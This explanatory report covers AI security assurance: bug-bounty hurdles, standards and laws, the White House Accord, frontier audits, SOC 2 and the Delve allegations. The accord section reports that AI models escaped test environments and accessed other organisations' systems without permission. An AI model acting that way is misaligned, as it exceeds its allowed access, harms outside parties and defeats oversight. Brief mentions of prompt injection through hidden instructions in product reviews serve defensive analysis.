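Large software suppliers are also disclosing more serious flaws, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026). The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* puts the June 2026 count at about 1,500 from 21 organisations. The highest monthly count before the surge was roughly 490, by Epoch AI's revised figures. The group is almost certain that some of the increase came from flaws becoming easier to find, but says that growing interest in looking for them may also have contributed.

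Worthless reports waste engineers' time, while valid reports that nobody acts on leave flaws that attackers may find with the same AI tools. Better filters can deal with the worthless reports, but acting on the valid ones requires more people to write and check repairs. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for this work. The kettle shop might have nobody who could repair its chatbot, in which case the flaws would remain even if a filter perfectly separated valid reports from worthless ones.

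### When entry hurdles help the company that pays

Platforms have tried several other ways to discourage poor reports. Cantina requires researchers to pay a deposit with each report. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam but refunds it if the report is an honest mistake. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to determine when such measures benefit the company paying the bounty.

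In the model, skilled researchers and criminal attackers race to find serious flaws. The company first sets a reward. Researchers then join if their expected gain, minus the effort of searching, covers the cost of the hurdle. Finally, the researchers and attackers each decide how hard to search. Each player's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their effort relative to their rivals' effort. The company pays a bounty if a researcher wins and suffers a breach if an attacker wins.

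The company's expected cost is

*C* = *K*(*m* × *a* × *D* + *n* × *r* × *p*) + *β* × *n* × *e*

Here *K* is the chance that a serious flaw remains when the company releases the software. There are *m* attackers, each with a chance *a* of finding the flaw first, and a successful attack does damage *D*. There are *n* researchers, each with a chance *r* of finding it first, and the reward is *p*. Each researcher puts in effort *e*, and *β* is the triage cost per unit of effort. The model assumes that the number of reports is proportional to the amount of searching.

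A higher hurdle makes some researchers leave. The company then pays for less triage and fewer bounties. But the hurdle does not apply to attackers, who do not submit reports, so they face fewer rivals. In the main numerical example, the hurdle rises by about a third and the number of researchers falls from 26 to 9. The table shows the results for several triage costs, in the model's units.

| Triage cost, *β* | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
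|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

If triage is free (*β* = 0), the hurdle leaves the company 1.18 units worse off, mostly through extra breaches. Each increase of 0.1 in *β* improves that result by about 0.56 units, so the company breaks even when *β* is about 0.21. A hurdle therefore helps companies for which reports are expensive to process. The break-even *β* rises with the damage from a breach, from 0.12 when *D* is 10 to 0.21 when it is 30 and 0.85 when it is 100. A bank would need a much heavier triage burden than a hobby site to benefit from a deposit rule.

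These results assume that the company leaves its reward unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its reward never gains from the hurdle. If it wants fewer reports, it can offer less money, as GitHub did, and save on bounties too. The hurdle can help when researchers would take part for no reward, because then the company cannot reduce their number by paying less. Curl may be close to this case, since reports kept coming after it ended its bounty.

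The model leaves out worthless reports, although platforms introduced these rules mainly to stop them. It therefore includes the harm of discouraging good researchers but not the main benefit of discouraging bad ones, and probably makes hurdles look worse than they are. The main example also assumes attackers win most races. With more realistic odds, the break-even point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so hurdles help more companies. Some of the evidence Oyama and colleagues cite suggests that attackers and researchers tend to look for different flaws, which would also reduce the harm.

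The model's *β* does not correspond to a dollar price, so a company cannot use it to tell which side of the threshold it is on. Oyama and colleagues offer a simpler test. A rule has helped if it saved more on triage and bounties than the drop in valid serious reports multiplied by the cost of a breach. Suppose a deposit rule saves $60,000 a year and the company receives two fewer valid serious reports. If a breach would cost $20,000, the extra damage can be at most $40,000, so the rule has helped. If a breach would cost $50,000, the damage could reach $100,000, but the test is inconclusive because attackers may never find those two flaws.

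A filter that rejects only worthless reports would be better than any general hurdle, because it would reduce triage work without driving away good researchers. Elastic's AI triage and HackerOne's automatic closures are attempts at this, but wrongful rejections also discourage good researchers. The security company GitGuardian, for example, reported leaked private keys and received no bounty because triage staff wanted proof that would have required a real attack. Demanding proof may also deter fewer spammers than it once did. Stenberg says producing a demonstration used to be hard work and now takes "a prompt or two".

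A platform may not notice when its hurdles do harm. In the main example, total search effort falls by 60%, but each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the platform would see rewards per researcher rise. The company could detect the fall in valid reports after about 13 valid reports, but it could detect the rise in breaches only after about 112 breaches.

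## What standards bodies and laws require

In every case so far, a company chose to have its product tested, but a law or a standard could make testing mandatory. To make sure that somebody attacks the kettle shop's chatbot, a rule would have to apply to the shop and require an attack on the running product. If the rule also required an outside tester and a public result, customers would have more reason to trust the result and could compare shops.

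None of the main instruments does all of this. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. NIST offers a voluntary risk framework and is drafting a cybersecurity profile for AI. ETSI, a European standards body best known for telecoms, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in 2025. The EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are binding. The White House Accord is a set of promises by six AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the largest AI developers.

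| Instrument | Whom does it bind? | Must someone attack the running product? | Must an outsider do it? | Must the company publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want the certificate | No | An outsider audits the management system | No, though it can show the certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | No, but it recommends evaluating security | No, but it recommends outsiders or staff who did not build the system | No |
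| NIST's draft cybersecurity profile | Nobody | No | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt it | It requires security testing before deployment | No, but it recommends one | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | It requires resistance to attack but prescribes no test | Usually not | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general models | Yes, but the target is the model | No | No |
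| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data | It requires regular testing of security, where appropriate | No | No |
| White House Accord | Six AI companies, voluntarily | Not specified | An outsider audits the company's controls | Not among the reported commitments |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Nobody | Auditors would evaluate systems as part of a wider audit | Yes | A summary |

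### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI. Private certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO itself. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK and ANAB in the US, check that the certifiers are competent, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what they should look for. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, so customers should check whether a certifier is accredited and by whom.

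The certifier's auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records. Suppose a chatbot vendor requires an engineer to test each release for prompt injection, and its records show that the engineer always did. The auditor can confirm this without testing the chatbot. If the engineer's attacks were weak, instructions in a product review could still steer the chatbot. The vendor could also have found the flaw, recorded it as an acceptable risk and still earned the certificate.

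Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the AI system. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a process audit, while a penetration test is technology-oriented. They think a good assessment needs both, because each is incomplete alone. They designed an assessment that combines interviews with a review of data, models and test results, and tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They did not try to show that better processes lead to better systems, which they say would take long studies in many fields. A company that treats its vendor's ISO certificate as evidence that a chatbot is secure is assuming that better processes do lead to better systems.

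The certificate does have some value, because a penetration test assesses a product on one date, while a good management system should ensure that someone tests the product again after the AI developer changes the model. However, the vendor chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so the shop should check that the chatbot is included.

### NIST's framework and its unfinished profile

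NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations evaluate and document how secure their AI systems are, with help from independent assessors or from experts on their own staff who did not build the system. Kim and colleagues class both the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves.

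*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) would apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against cyberattacks, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments in November, according to the *Cyber SI Profile*. The profile's new name follows an executive order of 29 September that required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

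The profile is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators and others may use it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care over cybersecurity. A deployer that had ignored it might then have trouble defending itself after a leak. This is unlikely to affect the kettle shop while the profile is still a draft.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and remedies for those attacks, with comments open until 18 December. Shared definitions could help a buyer compare reports from two testing firms, but the taxonomy does not require anyone to test.

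### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI's standard comes closest to describing what the shop needs. It divides responsibilities between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy and maintain it. One organisation can be both. The shop would be a system operator, as would a web agency that deploys the chatbot for it under contract.

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to meet the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. System operators "shall" test a system before they deploy it, but using independent security testers with relevant skills is only a recommendation. The shop could therefore meet the requirement by having its own staff try some attacks. The table shows the provisions most relevant to the chatbot.

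| Subject | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Operators test before deployment, with the developer's support | Operators and developers use independent testers |
| Findings | Developers tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators tell users | Developers share their test findings with operators |
| Model updates | Operators tell users before they update a model | Developers repeat security tests after a major update |
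| Suppliers | Operators investigate an outside provider before using it | Operators ensure that the provider follows the standard |
| Permissions | The AI system gets only the access to other systems that it needs | |

The rule on permissions would forbid the shop from giving its lookup tool an account that can edit orders.

The standard comes closest to requiring publication in its rule on unresolved threats. Since no developer can yet rule out prompt injection, the shop would arguably have to warn its customers about it. But a general warning would be much the same for every chatbot, so customers would not learn from it whether a tester had got into the shop's.

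The shop would also depend on other companies to meet some of its own requirements. For example, it can announce a model update in advance only if it knows about the update by then. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers help by offering previews of new models and separate versions of their APIs.

Operators may also consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when deciding how to deal with a threat. This is reasonable for a small company with limited money, but its tolerance for risk need not reflect its customers' losses, which made up most of the cost of the leak in the earlier example.

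ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. This made it a national standard in the countries concerned, but companies can ignore it unless a law or a contract refers to it. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, which suggests that following the standard gives a company no special legal status under the EU AI Act.

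A large customer could still write the standard into a contract, perhaps changing "should" to "shall" to make independent testing mandatory. A chatbot vendor with many business customers is more likely to face this demand than the shop, which sells kettles to individuals.

### The EU AI Act's two security duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, they must also protect against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model make mistakes.

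The duty falls mainly on the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, but neither article prescribes a penetration test. A provider would find it hard to show that its system resists attack without testing it against attacks, but it can largely decide which attacks to try and who carries them out. For most high-risk systems outside biometrics, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Outside assessors have a larger role for AI in products such as medical devices, which often need an outside assessment anyway.

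These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing them at the European Commission's request, missed their 2025 deadline. Their AI cybersecurity standard was still a draft when the negotiators agreed to the delay. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the matching part of the law. Until the cybersecurity standard is final, a provider has no official list of measures that would satisfy Article 15.

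Article 55 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only for general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which limits the duty to a small number of companies. These companies must attack their models, document the attacks, and use the results to reduce large-scale risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. They must also protect the models from theft and tampering.

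The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Act does not require an outside tester, but developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to use independent evaluators in many cases. These developers report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only in some circumstances.

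The model is the target of these tests, so, like Gray Swan's contests, they would not reveal a flaw in the shop's own chatbot.

### What reaches the shop's chatbot

Answering questions about kettles and issuing refunds are not high-risk uses under the AI Act, so Article 15 does not apply to the shop's chatbot. It would apply if the shop used a similar chatbot to choose between job applicants. Article 55 applies to the company that developed the underlying model.

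The AI Act's main rule for the chatbot is in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system unless this is already obvious. The duty falls on the provider, which would be the shop if an agency built the chatbot and the shop offered it under its own name. A label such as "AI assistant" at the top of the chat window would probably satisfy the rule without any testing.

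The Act also makes concessions to small firms, including simpler paperwork, lower assessment fees and smaller maximum fines. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, it is whichever is lower. If the shop's turnover were €4 million, its maximum fine would be €120,000.

The GDPR is more relevant to security testing. The chatbot handles personal data because it looks up customers' orders, and ETSI notes that anyone in the AI supply chain may have data protection duties. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the security measures work. The law does not specifically mention chatbots, and a shop with little personal data could argue that a simple internal check was enough. But if the chatbot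 leaked home addresses, a regulator could ask what the shop had tested beforehand, and a recent test report would help the shop answer.

That gives a shop with customers in the EU some legal reason to test, though not necessarily to hire an outsider. Nothing in the first table requires a shop that sells only in the United States to test its chatbot.

### The White House Accord

US policy has focused on the companies that develop the most advanced models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing such models. Fortune (2026) reports that the order set up a voluntary collaboration with AI companies. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May over concerns that an earlier version might weaken the country's lead on China.

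On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, including hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should do the same. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company deals with any problems.

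The concern about hacking arose because Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

The accord gave no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after meeting with the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

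The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to check. Because these standards are internal, an auditor could also be judging a company by rules the company wrote. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract.

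The commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms similarly. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Even if Congress did so, they would apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones), not to the kettle shop, which only rents one.

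### The case for auditing the largest developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described what a serious outside audit of an AI developer would involve. They argue that publishing more information cannot by itself create justified trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and outsiders would need expertise to interpret them. They also say the public should not rely on companies "checking their own homework", which has worked badly in other industries. An independent auditor could examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do.

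Most outside assessments of AI now rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and whether the findings are published. The proposal would give auditors access to staff, training records, governance documents and the inside of the models. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditors would assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

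Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Level 1 matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so the auditors hired under the accord will be unable to rule out such deception, however careful they are.

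The proposal's tests of independence are more specific than the reported terms of the accord:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms prevent a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, wait through a cooling-off period.

Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but could not influence the conclusions. Boards and executives would see the full report, regulators might see it in some cases, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met, for example after a model update.

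AEF-1 is a narrower standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluators' independence, their access to the system and how openly they can report. A developer could meet these conditions for one evaluation of one model without opening the rest of the company to an audit.

Some of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would benefit from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents. Their claim that the need is urgent should therefore be treated with caution, but they also know how much access developers currently give. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise and that there are too few good auditors. They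 propose an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

The proposal concerns developers whose models are no more than about a year behind the best available. If such a developer were audited, the kettle shop could learn whether the developer protects its customers' data and tests its models as it claims. The auditors would have no reason to look at the shop's system prompt or its refund limits.

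Payment is the hardest problem for the auditors' independence, because the audited company usually pays them and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but the accord leaves each company to hire its own. Companies also normally hire their own auditors for SOC 2 reports, and a chatbot vendor is far more likely to show the shop a SOC 2 report than a frontier audit.

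## Security reports paid for by the audited company: SOC 2 and the Delve case

A chatbot vendor might show a prospective customer, such as a bank, a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on the vendor's security controls. In the United States, only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can sign one. The AICPA, the profession's national body, sets the standards. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* dates this type of report to 2011.

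### What the auditor checks

The vendor writes much of the report, describing its system, signing a statement that the description is accurate, and listing its controls, such as "we close a departing employee's accounts within a day". The auditor decides how to test each control, records the results and writes the opinion. To test the control on departing employees, the auditor might pick 15 of the 60 people who left that year and compare the date each person left with the date their accounts were closed. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

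One shared report saves a lot of work when a bank has 500 suppliers to inspect or a vendor has 500 customers who each want an inspection. Buyers have particular reason to ask AI start-ups for a report, because many of these companies want access to customer records and have no track record. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*, describes how the compliance company Scytale sent an LED truck through New York Tech Week to warn start-ups that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2. Scytale sells SOC 2 compliance services, so its campaign is weak evidence of how many deals start-ups lose for lack of a report.

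An auditor can issue a clean SOC 2 report on a chatbot vendor without sending the chatbot a message. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None of these categories limits how often the model may obey instructions hidden in text such as a product review, an attack called prompt injection. If the vendor listed prompt injection tests among its controls, the auditor would mainly check that the tests took place, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would. The SOC 2 criteria don't require a penetration test either, although many vendors buy one.

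The report may also leave out the company that runs the model. A vendor can name OpenAI or Anthropic as a supplier and exclude that supplier's controls from the audit. The customer then needs a second report to learn about those controls.

The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers a second proposal, on how companies describe their systems. KPMG expects the new criteria to address AI. The AICPA has also combined SOC 2 with the AIUC-1 certificate in an offering, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

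### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build it. The company reached a valuation of $300 million and won a place at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In March 2026, an anonymous group of Delve customers accused the company of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) draws on the group's experience and on a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft audit reports. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) repeats the best-known allegation, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

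That figure is based on a single oddly worded sentence about endpoint security software, which DeepDelver found in 493 of the 494 files. Reports that share a sentence can still differ elsewhere, but DeepDelver also compared reports side by side. It says customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and alleges that everything else came from Delve's template. The one exception had its own long system description but the same controls and auditor's conclusions as the rest.

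The 259 Type II drafts are stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, all of them stated that the auditor could not test four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. The drafts reported, for example, that no company had lost a customer or made significant changes to its key staff. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. Whoever wrote that statement almost certainly did not check it for each company, though an auditor could still have corrected it later.

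DeepDelver also alleges that conclusions were written before there was evidence for them. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion while the spaces for the customer's description and signature were still blank. Spreadsheet rows containing only random keystrokes, such as "sdf", had also produced drafts.

Much therefore depends on what happened between the draft and the final report. DeepDelver says the final reports it obtained matched the drafts except for the auditor's digital signature, and shows examples from two companies. If that were true of all the reports, it would be hard to believe that the auditors had reached their own conclusions. But DeepDelver has published far fewer final reports than drafts, so there is less evidence for this claim.

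According to DeepDelver, Delve's "best offer" for SOC 2 began at $15,000 and fell to $13,000 during the sales call. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and included an ISO 27001 certificate (a general information security standard) and a 200-hour penetration test. Penetrify reports that Cobalt charges $1,800 for eight hours of testing. At that rate, 200 hours would cost $45,000, more than seven times the price of Delve's whole package. DeepDelver says the test never took place and that Delve told the customer an automated scan was enough. An audit firm allegedly quoted DeepDelver less than $2,000 for both audits.

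The account also reflects badly on Delve's customers. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and it kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective client false answers about the company's security.

### Delve's answer and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues SOC 2 reports. It says independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports, and customers may choose an auditor from outside Delve's network. It also says that shared wording is normal because many companies adopt the same set of controls, and that the board minutes and policies DeepDelver calls fake evidence are templates for customers to edit. In *Delve Announces Changes and New Customer Support Measures*, the company again denied faking evidence or signing reports.

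The defence explains similar controls better than it explains similar results. A hundred companies can reasonably make the same promise to delete a departing customer's data, but an auditor has to check separately whether each company had a customer leave.

Kaushik was more apologetic in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. The company removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automation that interacted with audit work, and offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. An attack would not make the data false, and Kaushik calls the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", which suggests at least the spreadsheet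 is genuine.

Y Combinator dropped Delve in early April. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by Wemoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports that customers or others affected filed a class action naming Delve in a California federal court on 21 April. The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name, and will act against members who broke professional standards. Chio, whose company sells software for checking suppliers, noted in May that the allegations remained unproven. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them by early December 2026.

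Customers who relied on the reports have to decide what to do without a ruling. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises Delve's customers to compare each conclusion in their reports with how their security works in practice, and to get written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out the tests.

### The profession's warning about fast and easy reports

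Accountants had complained about the wider market before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy described dozens of software vendors that promised SOC 2 in weeks or even hours. Most are not CPA firms, so they can't sign reports. Some send customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and advertise thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said any five reports from such a source could be identical apart from the client's logo.

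O'Brien and the other critics work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a reason to criticize fast reports. They acknowledge that the software saves time because it can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, replacing dozens of screenshots. They object that vendors who control an auditor's supply of clients can press the auditor to do less checking.

An auditor who depends on a software vendor for clients may also hesitate to fail that vendor's customers. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* advises CPAs to look closely at the terms of any business arrangement with a tool provider whose customers they audit.

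The AICPA has since changed its instructions to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. A copied report can look sound when read alone. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may compare about five audits from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably find that the work did not meet professional standards.

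This should make copying riskier. But an accounting firm normally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. The AICPA reduces this conflict somewhat by having experts recheck the reviewers' conclusions on selected audits.

### Why a lenient report sells

To illustrate Akerlof's used-car argument in *The Market for "Lemons"*, suppose three cars are worth $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 to their owners, and each is worth 20% more to a buyer.

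1. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer the average of what the cars are worth to them, $4,800.
2. The owner of the best car wants at least $6,000 and withdraws it.
3. Buyers realise this and lower their offer to $3,600, the average for the other two. The owner of the middle car then withdraws as well.
4. Only the worst car is left, and it sells for no more than $2,400.

All three sales would have benefited both sides, but two of them never happen.

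The quality of an audit report is also hard for its readers to see. For example, a careful audit might cost a chatbot vendor $20,000 and a lenient one $6,000, while a bank would sign a $100,000 contract on seeing either report. The vendor would keep $14,000 more by choosing the lenient audit. The careful auditor might also find a problem that delays the contract. Careful firms then have to spend fewer hours on each audit or lose clients, and the bank learns less and less from a clean report.

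This market is in one respect worse than Akerlof's used-car market, because a vendor may prefer a lenient auditor even when it knows exactly which auditors are strict. Strict audits mostly benefit the vendor's customers, whereas someone buying a car wants a good one and would pay extra if they could recognise it. The market also doesn't have to shrink as the used-car market does. If a bank requires SOC 2 reports, vendors will keep buying them even after everyone has stopped believing them.

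Customers who read the reports can make a careful audit worth buying. In the example, the careful audit costs $14,000 more, so it pays for itself once the chance that the bank would reject the lenient report exceeds 14%. If the vendor has ten such contracts at stake, the threshold falls to 1.4%. If it sells to 100 small shops at $500 a year each, the threshold is 28%, and shops without security staff are unlikely to read an auditor's test results.

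It is uncertain how many customers read these reports. DeepDelver says "quite a few" large companies never looked at its report, while others asked hard questions and wanted to see the penetration test, which had not taken place. DeepDelver's company lost several deals as a result. This is one company's recollection, but it suggests that some large buyers do reject vendors over weak reports.

### Websites with a trust seal

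Adverse selection occurs when the people or companies most eager for a deal are the ones the other side should least want. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) looked for it at TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals for websites to display.

Edelman started with a list of more than 500,000 websites that customers of a large US internet provider had visited, and recorded which held the seal. For an independent measure of trustworthiness, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software downloaded programs from each site to check for spyware, and gave each site a new email address to check whether spam arrived.

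SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity and when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

The seal probably attracted untrustworthy sites rather than making sites worse, because a site with something to hide gains more from a badge and will be keener to apply if the badge is easy to get. TRUSTe also certified privacy practices, so a site could follow its published policy and still send a lot of email. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

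SOC 2 may attract a better mix of applicants, because customers demand it from both careful and careless vendors. Nobody appears to have repeated Edelman's comparison for SOC 2. Cobalt could probably do so by comparing the serious findings of customers that had a SOC 2 report before their first test with those of similar customers that had none.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to keep the ordinary system and the rest to be audited under new rules.

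| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed price |
| Who rechecks the readings | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Engineering college staff repeat a random 20% |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |

To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers had independent staff take measurements at plants in both groups. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many reported readings clustered just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard.

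Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't be the only explanation for the improvement. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so it can't show how well any one would work alone. In SOC 2, random assignment without rechecks might just give a vendor a lenient auditor it had not chosen.

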